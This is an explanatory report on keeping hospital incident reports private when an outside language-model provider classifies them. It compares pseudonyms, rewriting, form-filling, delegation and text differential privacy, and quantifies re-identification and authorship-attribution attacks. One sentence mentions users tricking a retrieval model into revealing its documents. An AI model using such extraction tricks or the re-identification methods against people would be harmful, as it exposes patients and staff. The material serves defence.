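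Numbered placeholders help the classifier distinguish the people in a report, such as Thorley and Thornley. Some systems give each person the same pseudonym throughout the archive, so Agnes Thorley is always "Joan Whitcombe" or PATIENT_0417. This lets the hospital's staff follow a case across several reports, but it also lets the provider do so.

Suppose 12 reports concern Agnes Thorley, and the redactor always replaces her hospital number with the same code. The provider can collect the 12 reports and combine their details, even if the search never puts two of them in the same prompt. A single mistake then identifies them all. If the redactor has a 2 per cent chance of missing her name in each report, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her name at least once is

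$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.22$$

The report with the missed name also contains her code, so the provider can attach the name to the other 11.

Fixed pseudonyms also let the provider compare frequencies, even when the redactor makes no mistakes. If the hospital replaces each ward's name with a code, and one code appears in 22 per cent of the reports, the provider can look for a ward with a similar share of incidents in the hospital's published figures.

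The hospital can prevent both by restarting the numbering in every report, so that [NAME_1] means a different person each time. If it uses surrogates, it can draw new ones for each report. The classifier should lose little accuracy, because the six labels don't depend on whether a patient also appears in another report. The provider could still link reports through distinctive content such as the lighthouse.

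### Writing style

A redacted report also keeps its writer's habits, such as sentence length, punctuation and favourite words. These can help identify the member of staff who reported the incident, which matters if a nurse has reported a colleague's mistake in confidence.

Removing names from a text does little to hide its author. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained two programs to identify which of 20 people at Enron wrote an email. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. The first program, which counts short sequences of letters and words, was right for 94 per cent of new emails, and for 85 per cent after the researchers removed the names at the end and any quoted text. The accuracy of the second, a neural network called LUAR, fell from 71 to 58 per cent.

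Rewriting worked much better. When a small language model rewrote the emails to sound clear and professional, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71 to 19 per cent. On personal blogs by 50 authors, it fell from 82 to 15 per cent. On news articles it hardly changed, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the subject was still recognisable after rewriting. The same could happen with incident reports if one pharmacist writes most of those about chemotherapy.

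Consistent pseudonyms for the reporters would make style a stronger clue, because an attacker could pool each reporter's messages. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author once Malik and Awan pooled eight original messages from each. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting that directly targets an author's style. The method uses a language model with 3 billion parameters to describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five texts, then to rewrite other texts to suppress those habits. The table shows how well a classifier could identify 10 bloggers after the rewriting. Perplexity measures how unlikely the wording is according to another language model, so a high number usually means the text is hard to read.

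| Version of the text | Attribution F1 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 41 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 46.8–53.1 | 816–1,080 |
| DP-Prompt, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 58.1 | 928 |
| DP-Prompt, $\varepsilon = 25$ | 7.1 | 8,770 |
| Style-guided rewriting | 26.0 | 42 |

DP-Prompt at its strongest setting hid authors' identities best but made the text almost unreadable. At the weaker setting, it hid them less well than ordinary paraphrasing did. The figure for style-guided rewriting is for an attacker who trained only on original texts. On restaurant and shop reviews, rewriting lowered such an attacker's score from 77 to 21 per cent, but an attacker who retrained on rewritten reviews scored 35 per cent.

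These programs need samples of each person's writing and choose from a short list of authors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single text, with no writing samples, list of authors or web access, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of 15,136 reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, although neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public. On a sample of 2,000 of these reviews, giving the model a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 per cent.

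Desai and colleagues didn't redact the texts, and the models used the content as well as the style. Success also depended on the writer's familiarity to the model and the length of the text. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76 per cent of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. It correctly attributed 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000 words. A nurse who has published nothing is therefore unlikely to be identified from a 120-word report, but a consultant with many articles online is at greater risk.

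If staff also use the provider's chatbot from personal accounts, the provider may have its own samples of their writing. It could then compare the reports with those conversations, as Malik and Awan's programs compared new emails with old ones.

Paraphrasing partly protected against the frontier models. On a smaller set of private reviews, it reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon from about 41 to about 15 per cent.

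### What the retrieved examples reveal about a masked report

The search for examples can reveal a word that the redactor removed. Suppose a new report states that a patient waited five hours for gallbladder surgery because an earlier operation overran. The hospital redacts the type of operation from new reports but not from old ones.

The embedding model runs on the hospital's computer and receives the original text, including the word "gallbladder". The database finds the eight old reports whose embeddings are closest to the new report's, and all eight concern gallbladder surgery. The redactor then changes the new report to "waited five hours for [OPERATION]", and the software sends it to the provider with the eight examples. The provider can guess the missing word from the examples because the search used that word to choose them.

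Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Let $p$ be the chance that a retrieved example concerns gallbladder surgery when the new report does, and $q$ the chance when the new report concerns another operation. After $k$ gallbladder examples, and treating them as independent,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{k}$$

Suppose 5 per cent of the hospital's operations are on the gallbladder, so the odds start at 1 to 19. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.04, each gallbladder example multiplies the odds by 15. One example raises the probability from 5 to 44 per cent, and two raise it to 92 per cent. The eight examples aren't independent, because the search chose them all for their similarity to the same text. But even if they gave only as much information as two independent ones, the provider would be right to guess a gallbladder operation more than nine times in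 ten.

Masking the operation in the old reports as well would help, but words such as "gallstones" or "bile" could still reveal it.

The numbers in this argument are invented. The experiments summarised in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concern a different leak, in which retrieved examples expose the stored records. The hospital could measure the effect on its own archive by having a local model guess masked operations, first from the new report alone and then with the eight examples. The increase in correct guesses would show how much information the search gives away.

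### Searching with the redacted text

The hospital can avoid this by redacting the new report before the search. The word "gallbladder" then can't affect which examples the database returns, so they are more likely to be reports of other long waits. The provider might still learn the operation if another detail, such as the lighthouse, leads the search to an old report that is about the same patient and names the operation.

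Searching with less information can return less useful examples. When Zhu and colleagues masked every entity in an archive, many of the neighbours changed. But their queries were unredacted, so part of the change may come from comparing original text with masked text. Redacting the queries too could reduce this mismatch.

For this report, the redacted search might even work better, because the label "delayed treatment" depends on the wait, not the organ. The operation might matter more in an equipment report, because similar operations use similar instruments.

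A compromise is to search with the original text but limit how many examples can share a subject. If no operation appears in more than two of the eight examples, and every example names one, the provider sees at least four possible operations. The software would also have to shuffle the examples, because listing the most similar report first would point to the right operation.

The hospital could instead send the same eight examples with every report. These would reveal nothing about a particular report, but the hospital would lose the benefit of retrieval. A carefully chosen fixed set might still do better than the random examples that lowered accuracy for Mishra and colleagues. The hospital can test this locally.

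### Labels, instructions and network traffic

Every prompt also includes the list of categories and their definitions, which describe what the organisation is worried about. The hospital's six categories are too ordinary to reveal much. If the hospital added a seventh called "suspected theft of opioids by staff", the provider would learn of the suspicion from the first prompt that included it, whatever the report was about. The date of the change could also show when an internal investigation began.

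Redacting the reports doesn't remove the sensitive category from the prompt, because the model needs to know what the categories mean. The hospital can instead ask the provider for a broad label, such as "medication", then use a local model or the neighbour vote to pick out the suspected thefts among those reports. This keeps the theft category out of the prompt, though the local method may be less accurate.

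The number of requests is informative too. If the hospital normally sends 500 reports a month and sends 400 in one week, the provider can tell that something has gone wrong. Sending a fixed number each day would hide the increase but delay the labels for some reports.

Someone watching the network between the hospital and the provider can also count requests. Encryption hides the words but usually not the size and timing of the messages. Inferring content from such clues is called traffic analysis. The size of the answer could be enough to reveal which label the model chose. "Falls" has five characters, "violence" eight, "equipment" nine and "medication" ten, while "delayed treatment" and "mistaken identity" both have 17. If the rest of each response had a constant size, the observer could identify four of the six labels exactly. The hospital can prevent this by asking the model to answer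 with a single letter from A to F, which the hospital's software turns back into a label.

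## Rewriting the text or sending only what the label needs

Redaction works poorly when a report implies a patient's identity or a merger instead of stating it. The hospital can instead rewrite the whole report until a model can no longer guess the secret, or keep the report in-house and send only a few facts chosen from fixed lists.

### Guessing and rewriting in turns

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) proposed adversarial anonymisation. The user first lists the attributes to hide. In each round, one model reads the current text and tries to infer those attributes, and a second model removes or generalises the phrases that revealed them. The loop ends when the first model can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

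For the hospital's report, the list might include the patient's former job and any unannounced change to the organisation. In the first round, the guesser would infer the job from the lighthouse and the merger from "the two boards". The rewriter might then drop the lighthouse and shorten the last sentence to "Night cover was thin because of a planned move". If the next guess was still a reorganisation, another round might leave only "Night cover was thin", and the report would still describe a fall.

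Staab and colleagues tested the loop on comments by 426 Reddit users, covering eight attributes such as age, location and income. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3 per cent after Microsoft's Azure redaction service had masked them. After three rounds of the loop it inferred 45.3 per cent, and after five rounds 41.6 per cent. GPT-4 protected the text better in two rounds of rewriting with the guesses than in five rounds without them. The information that survived was mostly broad. After three rounds the attacker named the right country in 46.1 per cent of cases, but the right city in only 1.3 per cent.

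Llama 3.1-70B, an open-weight model, anonymised text nearly as well as GPT-4, so the hospital could run the loop on its own machines. But Staab and colleagues suggest that ordinary masking may suit patient records better, because it changes only the masked words. A rewriter could alter a dose or leave out a six-hour wait, and the classifier might need either detail.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) changed the goal of the rewriting to adding hints of a false attribute value, so that a text by a 30-year-old seems to come from someone aged 45. The loop stops as soon as the guesser gets the attribute wrong, which took one round for more than 80 per cent of the texts. On 525 synthetic conversations, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 7.2 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for Staab's loop. The 7.2 per cent figure may overstate the protection, because the same model,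 Phi-3-small, both anonymised the texts and attacked them. With three other anonymising models, the attacker's accuracy was between 13.5 and 15.4 per cent.

When a model rated the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented content, IncogniText scored 92.2 out of 100 and Staab's loop scored 98.8. IncogniText scored lower because the model counted the false hints as invented content. Changing a patient's age would rarely affect the label of an incident report, but inserting a false drug or device could.

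### Rewriting with the label in mind

Neither method checks whether the rewritten text still supports the right label. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, added that check in a system called RUPTA. One model lists its $K$ best guesses at the personal information. The privacy score is the position of the correct answer in that list, or $K+1$ if the answer is missing. Another model rates how well the text supports the correct label. RUPTA first edits the text until the privacy score reaches $K+1$, then tries to improve the label rating without lowering the privacy score.

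Yang and colleagues tested the methods on occupation classification, using a classifier trained on original text. In the table, "identified" means that GPT-4 could name the subject of a celebrity biography, and "inferred" means that it could guess a personal attribute from Reddit comments. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Biographies: identified | Biographies: label accuracy | Reddit: inferred | Reddit: label accuracy |
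|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100 | 99.6 | 49.8 | 58.5 |
| Azure redaction | 78.2 | 92.5 | 45.9 | 57.0 |
| Staab's loop | 52.9 | 92.0 | 35.4 | 21.3 |
| IncogniText | 58.1 | 88.3 | 37.6 | 13.5 |
| RUPTA with GPT-4 | 52.7 | 96.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| RUPTA with Mixtral | 67.8 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 43.5 |

On the Reddit comments, Staab's loop removed more than half of the classifier's accuracy. RUPTA with Mixtral gave about the same protection and kept twice as much accuracy. Clues to someone's occupation probably overlap with clues to their income and education, which would make this task unusually hard. The hospital's categories overlap less with its patients' attributes, so the hospital might lose less accuracy.

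However, RUPTA needs the correct label while it rewrites. The hospital has labels for its old reports but not for new ones. It could use a local model's best guess instead, but if that guess were wrong, RUPTA would favour wording that supported the wrong label.

All these privacy figures also depend on the attacker used in the test. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization* offers no formal guarantee, and *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes this kind of protection as weaker than differential privacy but easier to apply.

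### Rewriting against agents that search the web

A model without web access may miss a clue that a search would link to a name. Li and colleagues, in the work on the Anthropic interviews, designed their rewriting system, AURA, for attackers that can search the web. A model with web search first reads the original transcript and adds any other identifying details to the usual eight attributes. AURA then runs Staab's loop and compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. It writes several replacements for those passages alone and chooses the version that leaks least. If versions tie, it chooses the one that keeps the most useful content.

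The table shows how many of 53 identifiable interviews three attacking models could still link to the right person or small group. The last column gives the share of paired facts that a model could still recover. Each pair links a fact about the interviewee's background to something they said.

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Paired facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
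| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Staab's loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, wider list | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

Most of AURA's privacy advantage comes from the wider list, but a web-searching model has to read the raw text to make that list, so an outside service would receive the unprotected report. Even a local model would have to send queries to a search engine, and a query about a fall involving a former lighthouse keeper could identify the patient. With the fixed list of eight attributes and Qwen3.5-27B, which the hospital could run itself, attackers identified between four and nine of the 53.

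Wen and Li tested simpler defences on the 143 synthetic interviews that they had also masked with Presidio. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones changed only 0.85 per cent of the characters but cut the attackers' mean accuracy from 75.1 to 34.2 per cent. All 12 attacker configurations failed on 44 of the interviews. In other interviews, some reasoning models noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

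Wen and Li also trained a small open-weight model to find identifying passages, using records of what earlier attackers had searched for and found. Redacting the passages it chose reduced mean accuracy to 35.1 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent for Presidio. The hospital could run such a model locally, but one trained on interviews about work might not recognise the distinctive details in an incident report.

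### Why an instruction can't bind a provider

Wen and Li's privacy instruction worked better overall than any of these edits, cutting mean accuracy to 21.6 per cent, but its effect varied greatly between models. Two configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, named nobody correctly, although Gemini still retrieved the person's name in 62 per cent of the interviews. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it. Across all the models, 58 per cent of the responses that withheld a name described the person in detail, for example by giving their institution and research area.

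An instruction in the hospital's prompt applies only to the model's response, not to what the provider's staff or its other software do with the report. A contract can restrict those uses, but the hospital would have to trust the provider to comply.

Removing the text before the model sees it is more reliable. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses a separate model to redact the retrieved documents according to written rules, then passes only the redacted version to the model that answers. Its purpose is to stop users from typing commands that trick the answering model into revealing its documents. It would also keep the removed text from a provider if the hospital ran the redacting model itself.

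### Sending fields instead of text

Instead of removing information from the full report, the hospital could send only what the label needs. A local model would read the report and fill in a short form to send to the provider. The table shows a possible form for the report about Agnes Thorley.

| Field | Permitted values | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| Main object involved | medicine, device, document, floor or furniture, none | floor or furniture |
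| Wait for treatment | none, under an hour, one to four hours, longer, unknown | none |
| Identity check | passed, failed, omitted, irrelevant, unknown | irrelevant |
| Threat or force | none, words, physical, both, unknown | none |
| Physical harm | none, minor, moderate, severe, unknown | unknown |
| Person's movement | fell, slipped without falling, moved by staff, none, unknown | fell |

The provider would not see the lighthouse or the merger, because no field covers them. Each old report retrieved as an example would also have to be reduced to six values and a label.

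A program can check every value against the permitted list and block anything else. The local model might choose the wrong value, but it couldn't send a name by mistake, as a redactor or rewriter can.

### How much a form can reveal

The fixed lists also limit the amount of information in the message. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If $X$ is the report and $M$ is a message with $N$ possible values, then

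$$I(X;M) \le H(M) \le \log_2 N$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the message before it arrives, and $I(X;M)$ is the information the message gives about the report. Six fields with five values each allow $5^6 = 15{,}625$ messages, so one message discloses at most 13.9 bits on average.

Singling out one of 40,000 equally likely patients takes $\log_2 40{,}000$, or about 15.3 bits. A form with 15,625 possible results carries less information than that, so it cannot give every patient a different result. Even with fields designed to reveal identities, someone guessing the patient from the form would be right at most $15{,}625/40{,}000$ of the time, or about 39 per cent.

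This limit is an average over patients, so it doesn't protect any particular one. In principle, 15,624 patients could each have a unique combination while the other 24,376 shared the last one. A severe injury involving a device and physical force might have happened only once, and someone who had read about it in a newspaper could recognise the form. They would then learn the form's remaining values, but recognising a full report would reveal all its other details. The hospital can reduce the risk by counting how often each combination occurs in its archive and merging values that produce rare ones.

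A few bits can also reveal an important secret. Whether a merger is planned is a single yes-or-no fact, so a 13.9-bit limit doesn't rule out revealing it. The form keeps the merger secret only because none of its fields depends on the merger. A field for the cause of a staff shortage, with "relocation" among its values, would reveal part of the secret.

The limit applies to a single form, so if the provider can tell that 12 forms concern the same patient, together they could disclose up to 167 bits. If the software searches for examples with the original text, its choice of examples could reveal up to 83 more bits about the new report, because there are about $2^{83}$ ways to choose eight reports from 5,000. If it searches with the six values instead, the examples reveal nothing about the new report that the form hasn't already disclosed.

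Free text has no comparably useful limit. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{120}$ possible 120-word sequences, which gives a limit of about 1,595 bits. A real report contains far less information because most of those sequences are nonsense, but even a tenth of that limit is ten times what is needed to single out one patient. Redaction and rewriting remove information, but nobody can calculate how much remains in the wording. Adding an "other details" box to the form would create the same problem, because 12 free words could hold up to 159 bits.

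### Letting a local model decide what to send

A fixed form suits a task that the hospital knows in advance. For varied requests, a local model can select what the outside model needs each time. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) call this privacy-conscious delegation in *PAPILLON*. In their system, the local model writes a prompt without the private details, the outside model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original request.

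In a test on 237 real chatbot requests, PAPILLON used Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. In 85.5 per cent of cases, a judging model rated the final answer at least as good as the one the user had received from ChatGPT or GPT-4. The prompts sent to the remote model revealed 7.5 per cent of the private details. With a much smaller local model, Llama-3.2-1B, quality fell to 58.0 per cent and leakage rose to 39.3 per cent, so the local model has to be fairly capable.

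Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a rewriter to send a sensitive detail only if the task needs it. A peanut allergy matters when someone asks for snacks for a hike, but not when they ask for a program to rename files. The rewriter beat PAPILLON on average, but a judging model still found that 39.6 per cent of its prompts contained details that together could identify someone. Rewriters also invent details. In one medical question, this rewriter added a pet Chihuahua that was not in the original.

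Delegation becomes riskier when the outside model can ask questions. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a test from emergency-department records in which remote "specialists" could ask for one more fact, sometimes about the patient's job or home. An untrained local model, Gemma 4 12B, was told to protect privacy but revealed at least one of the test's invented personal details in 94.3 per cent of cases. By linking each patient's visits, an attacker could narrow 92 per cent of patients to ten or fewer people in a register of 205,504. PAPILLON reduced that share to 8 per cent, and PrivMeSA, which trains the local model by rewarding it for revealing little over the whole conversation, reduced it to zero.

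The hospital could also send fewer reports to the remote model. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that a local model needn't consult the remote one about every request, and *Privacy-R1* (2025) trains a program to decide which parts of a request go to which model. The hospital might send only the reports on which the neighbour vote is close, but the provider would then know that every report it received was difficult.

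*AVEC* (2025) hides that decision with the same kind of randomness used in the nurses' survey. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the software would reverse about 27 per cent of the decisions, sending some easy reports and keeping some difficult ones. That seems a bad choice for the hospital, because it would disclose more reports to hide a fact that is usually harmless.

### When the local model could assign the label

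Form-filling and delegation are both somewhat circular. To fill in the form, the local model has to work out whether someone fell, whether treatment was late and whether staff confused two patients, and those answers nearly determine the label. The provider's model also has less information than the local model, so it can help only through better reasoning or wider knowledge.

The table compares local models working alone with the same models when they could consult a remote one. Each row uses its own scale from 0 to 100, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

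| Test | Local model alone | With delegation | Remote model with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot requests, PAPILLON | 81.5 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| General and medical requests, PAPILLON | 74.0 | 70.7 | 89.8 |
| General and medical requests, Huang's rewriter | 74.0 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Emergency records, PrivMeSA | 56.2 | 59.2 | 62.3 |

In the first test, sending redacted requests straight to the remote model scored 77.2, worse than using the local model alone. PAPILLON also did worse than the local model alone in the second test. The local score for the emergency records comes from a model trained on the task. That model scored 48.5 without training, so training improved the result more than consulting the remote model did.

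With the emergency records, consulting the remote model helped on one task but not the other. The trained local model was 71.3 per cent accurate at predicting whether a patient would go home, almost the same as the remote model with the full record, and consultation lowered this to 69.2 per cent. For diagnosis, with 94 categories in the test set, consultation raised accuracy from 30.5 to 38.0 per cent. The hospital's six categories look more like the first task. A scheme with hundreds of codes, or one that depended on rare drug interactions, might justify consulting a remote model.

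Before sending anything, the hospital can check this by having the local model fill in forms for its labelled reports, then training a simple classifier to predict the label from the six values. If the classifier makes few mistakes, the provider's model can add little. Otherwise, staff can read the misclassified reports to see whether the form omits something important or the local model filled it in incorrectly. A provider's model given the same forms couldn't recover information missing from them.

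## Adding random noise to text before it is sent

Unlike redaction and rewriting, local differential privacy gives a guarantee that applies even to a better attacker than the one in the test. The hospital randomises each report on its own computers and sends only the randomised version, so the guarantee holds against the provider, its staff and anyone who later obtains its logs. But noise strong enough to hide a report's confidential details also hides most of its meaning.

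### Why any two reports must look alike

Ordinary differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. A provider receives one text at a time, so the local version compares any two texts at all. For every pair of reports $x$ and $x'$ and every possible output $z$,

$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = z]$$

At a small epsilon, a report of a fall and a report of an overdose must be almost equally likely to produce any given output.

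The simplest way to meet this definition is k-ary randomised response, which extends the nurses' coin-flipping survey from two possible answers to $k$. It keeps the true value with probability

$$\Pr[\text{keep}] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other $k-1$ values at random. With the hospital's six categories, it would keep the right label 35 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 80 per cent at $\varepsilon = 3$.

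If the six labels are equally common, those figures are also the highest accuracy the provider can reach under any local mechanism with the same epsilon for the whole report. But reaching that accuracy requires the hospital to work out the label first and then randomise it, and a hospital that can do that doesn't need the provider. A mechanism that works without the label has to spread its protection over everything in the report.

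Words are harder to protect than labels because there are many more of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000, randomised response at $\varepsilon = 3$ keeps a word only 0.2 per cent of the time and otherwise replaces it, almost always with an unrelated word. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, rejected strict local differential privacy for this reason. They used metric differential privacy, which allows a mechanism to choose words with similar meanings more often.

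### Adding noise to word vectors

The method of Feyisetan and colleagues adds noise to a text one word at a time. It looks up the word's embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, adds a random vector to it, and outputs the word whose embedding is closest to the result. With a little noise, "The patient fell beside her bed" might become "The patient slipped beside her mattress". With a lot of noise, it might become "The tariff fell cobalt her orchestra".

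The noise has the same form as the noise RemoteRAG adds to a search query. For embeddings of 300 numbers, the random vector has an average length of 300 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 15 at $\varepsilon = 20$.

The guarantee is also like RemoteRAG's, and weakens as the distance between two inputs grows. Here the distance $d$ between two texts adds up the distances between their first words, their second words and so on. The chances of getting any given output from one text or the other can differ by a factor of at most

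$$e^{\varepsilon d}$$

Suppose that "fell" is 1 unit from "slipped" and 4 units from "overdose". At $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor is at most 20 for the first pair but can reach about 163,000 for the second. The provider may be unsure whether the patient fell or slipped, but the guarantee does little to stop it from learning that the report concerns a fall.

A classifier needs that information, so the method is usable only because its guarantee is weaker. But the weaker guarantee doesn't protect the subject of a text, which here is the merger. A provider that couldn't tell "river" from "canal" or "boards" from "committees" would still learn that two organisations were about to sign something.

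The distance term also makes epsilon hard to interpret, because the meaning of epsilon changes with the embedding model. Feyisetan and colleagues say they don't claim a guarantee in the traditional sense. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) defines the usual distance only for sentences of the same length, so the formula doesn't protect the number of words in a report.

Rare words may also survive the noise unchanged, because some have so few close neighbours in the embedding space that the original remains the nearest word even after a large random vector is added. These words could include surnames and the names of rare drugs, which the hospital most wants to hide. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) addresses this by stretching the noise in some directions to fit how the embeddings are spread out.

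### Choosing among similar words

SanText, which Yue, Du and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, skips the random vector and draws a replacement directly from the vocabulary. The chance of replacing $x$ with $y$ falls with the distance between their embeddings:

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] = C_x\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon\, d(x, y)}$$

The constant $C_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "fell" has five close synonyms at distance 1 and 10,000 unrelated words at distance 4. The table shows what SanText would send in place of "fell".

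| Epsilon | "Fell" itself | A synonym | An unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| 4.5 | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| 6 | 76% | 19% | 5% |

Each unrelated word is unlikely to be chosen, but there are so many that at $\varepsilon = 3$ they are together more likely than the synonyms. When $\varepsilon$ is large enough to make unrelated words rare, the original word is usually sent unchanged. In this example, no value of $\varepsilon$ produces mostly synonyms.

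*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduces CusText, which gives each word its own set of permitted replacements. A small set for "fell" could exclude the 10,000 unrelated words. But if "slipped" is in the set for "fell" and not in the set for "overdose", a provider that reads "slipped" knows the original word wasn't "overdose". The privacy guarantee can therefore hold only between words that have the same set of possible replacements.

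1-Diffractor arranges the vocabulary in one-dimensional lists, with similar words near each other, and replaces each word with the one a random number of places along a list. With standard geometric noise, a word would stay unchanged 46 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 90 per cent at $\varepsilon = 3$.

Yue and colleagues also proposed SanText+, which treats frequent words as harmless and leaves most of them unchanged. They report that, at the same epsilon, their approach was on average 28 per cent more accurate than vector noise at judging the sentiment of film reviews. They trained the classifier on sanitised text. The hospital can't do this with a provider's hosted model, although retrieved examples sanitised by the same mechanism might partly compensate. SanText+ is also better suited to hiding names than plans. "The unit moves across the river in March, after the two boards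 sign" contains hardly any rare words, so much of the sentence could reach the provider unchanged.

### The epsilon of a whole report

All these mechanisms state their epsilon per word. If the hospital spends an epsilon of 3 on each of a report's 120 words, composition gives a total of

$$120 \times 3 = 360$$

The factor $e^{360}$ is about $10^{156}$. An epsilon of only 10.6 allows a factor of 40,000, which is enough to raise the probability that a guess at the patient's identity is correct from one in 40,000 to about one half. A bound of 360 therefore guarantees no practical protection for the report as a whole. To bring the total epsilon down to 1, the hospital would have to use an epsilon of 0.008 for each word, which would replace the text with random words.

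The total applies to two reports that differ in every word. If two reports differ only in the patient's surname, which appears once, the factor is $e^{3}$, or about 20. That is useful protection if nothing else in the text points to her. The 14 words from "because the unit moves" to "sign" reveal the merger, and the factor for those is $e^{42}$, or more than a billion billion. These calculations use the strict definition. With a distance term, the software multiplies each word's epsilon by a distance, so 360 isn't on the same scale.

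DP-Prompt, which paraphrases a text with a language model, has even larger epsilon values. Bodea and colleagues ran it at 150, 200 and 250 in their comparison of redaction with noise in a retrieval system. The factor is about $10^{65}$ at 150 and $10^{108}$ at 250. These values also apply to each token the model writes, and every token depends on the whole report, so a paraphrase of 100 tokens at the strictest setting, 150, has a total epsilon of 15,000.

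### What a large epsilon means in practice

Epsilon is an upper limit on leakage, so a mechanism with an enormous epsilon could still reveal little. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, tested this for six mechanisms. They gave an attacker a noisy text and two candidate originals, one of them the true source, and asked which it came from. They then converted the share of correct answers, $p$, into an empirical epsilon, which amounts to

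$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is a cautious estimate from 10,000 trials. An attacker who is right 75 per cent of the time gives 1.1, the same as the nurses' survey. With that number of trials the measure can't exceed 7.54, even if the attacker is always right.

Mechanisms with the same stated epsilon leaked very different amounts of information. ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to the embedding of a whole sentence, had an empirical epsilon close to zero even when the stated epsilon was 1,000 or more. The mechanisms that work token by token leaked much more. At $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, DP-Prompt reproduced a customer's request not to share their name or email address, changing only the capital letters. At $\varepsilon = 10$, its output for the same text began "Imagesated was 70 contacts too People distinguish".

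Text that leaked little was often useless. ADePT turned the customer's request into a string of unrelated words, and DP-BART turned it into an invitation to view "the latest edition". Their noise also hid less than the final text suggests. At high epsilons, the attacker could nearly always tell which sentence the embeddings came from by comparing them before and after the noise was added. The program that turned the noisy embedding back into words then lost most of the remaining information.

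Text can be too distorted for some uses and still be traceable to the original. One mechanism changed "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing", and a language model still matched the two. The test was easy because the only other candidate was a short question about an airport code, but a provider that already suspected a few incidents would have much the same task. The hospital could run this test on its own reports with a local model. If the model matched few of them correctly, that would be encouraging but not a guarantee, because another attacker might do better.

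### Scrambling characters

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised response to single characters. Here $k$ is 94, the number of printable characters other than the space. At $\varepsilon = 5.5$, the software keeps each character with probability 0.72 and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93. It sends the damaged text to the provider's model with an instruction to repair it and then do the task.

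The method relies on common words being easier to recover from noise than rare ones. A reader can recognize "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" as "Please call a doctor" because the words are familiar and each one makes the others easier to guess. But if the surname Chervy becomes "Ch%r$y", a reader could also take it for Cherry, Charly or Sherry. The software adds noise without first detecting names, so it also scrambles an identity number that a redactor would miss.

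Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows how much GPT-4o mini restored in the medical records. The second column follows from the formula for randomised response.

| Epsilon per character | Characters kept | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 49% | 17.9% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
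| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7 | 92% | 92.5% | 74.1% |

They recommend 5.5 for GPT-4o mini and 6 for Llama-3.1 8B. At 5.5, summaries of the restored text were about 80 per cent similar to summaries of the original. At similar levels of protection, the summaries were better than those produced with vector noise. Presidio, which only masks what it detects, also kept summaries useful, but it has no setting for trading accuracy against protection. None of these tests measured classification.

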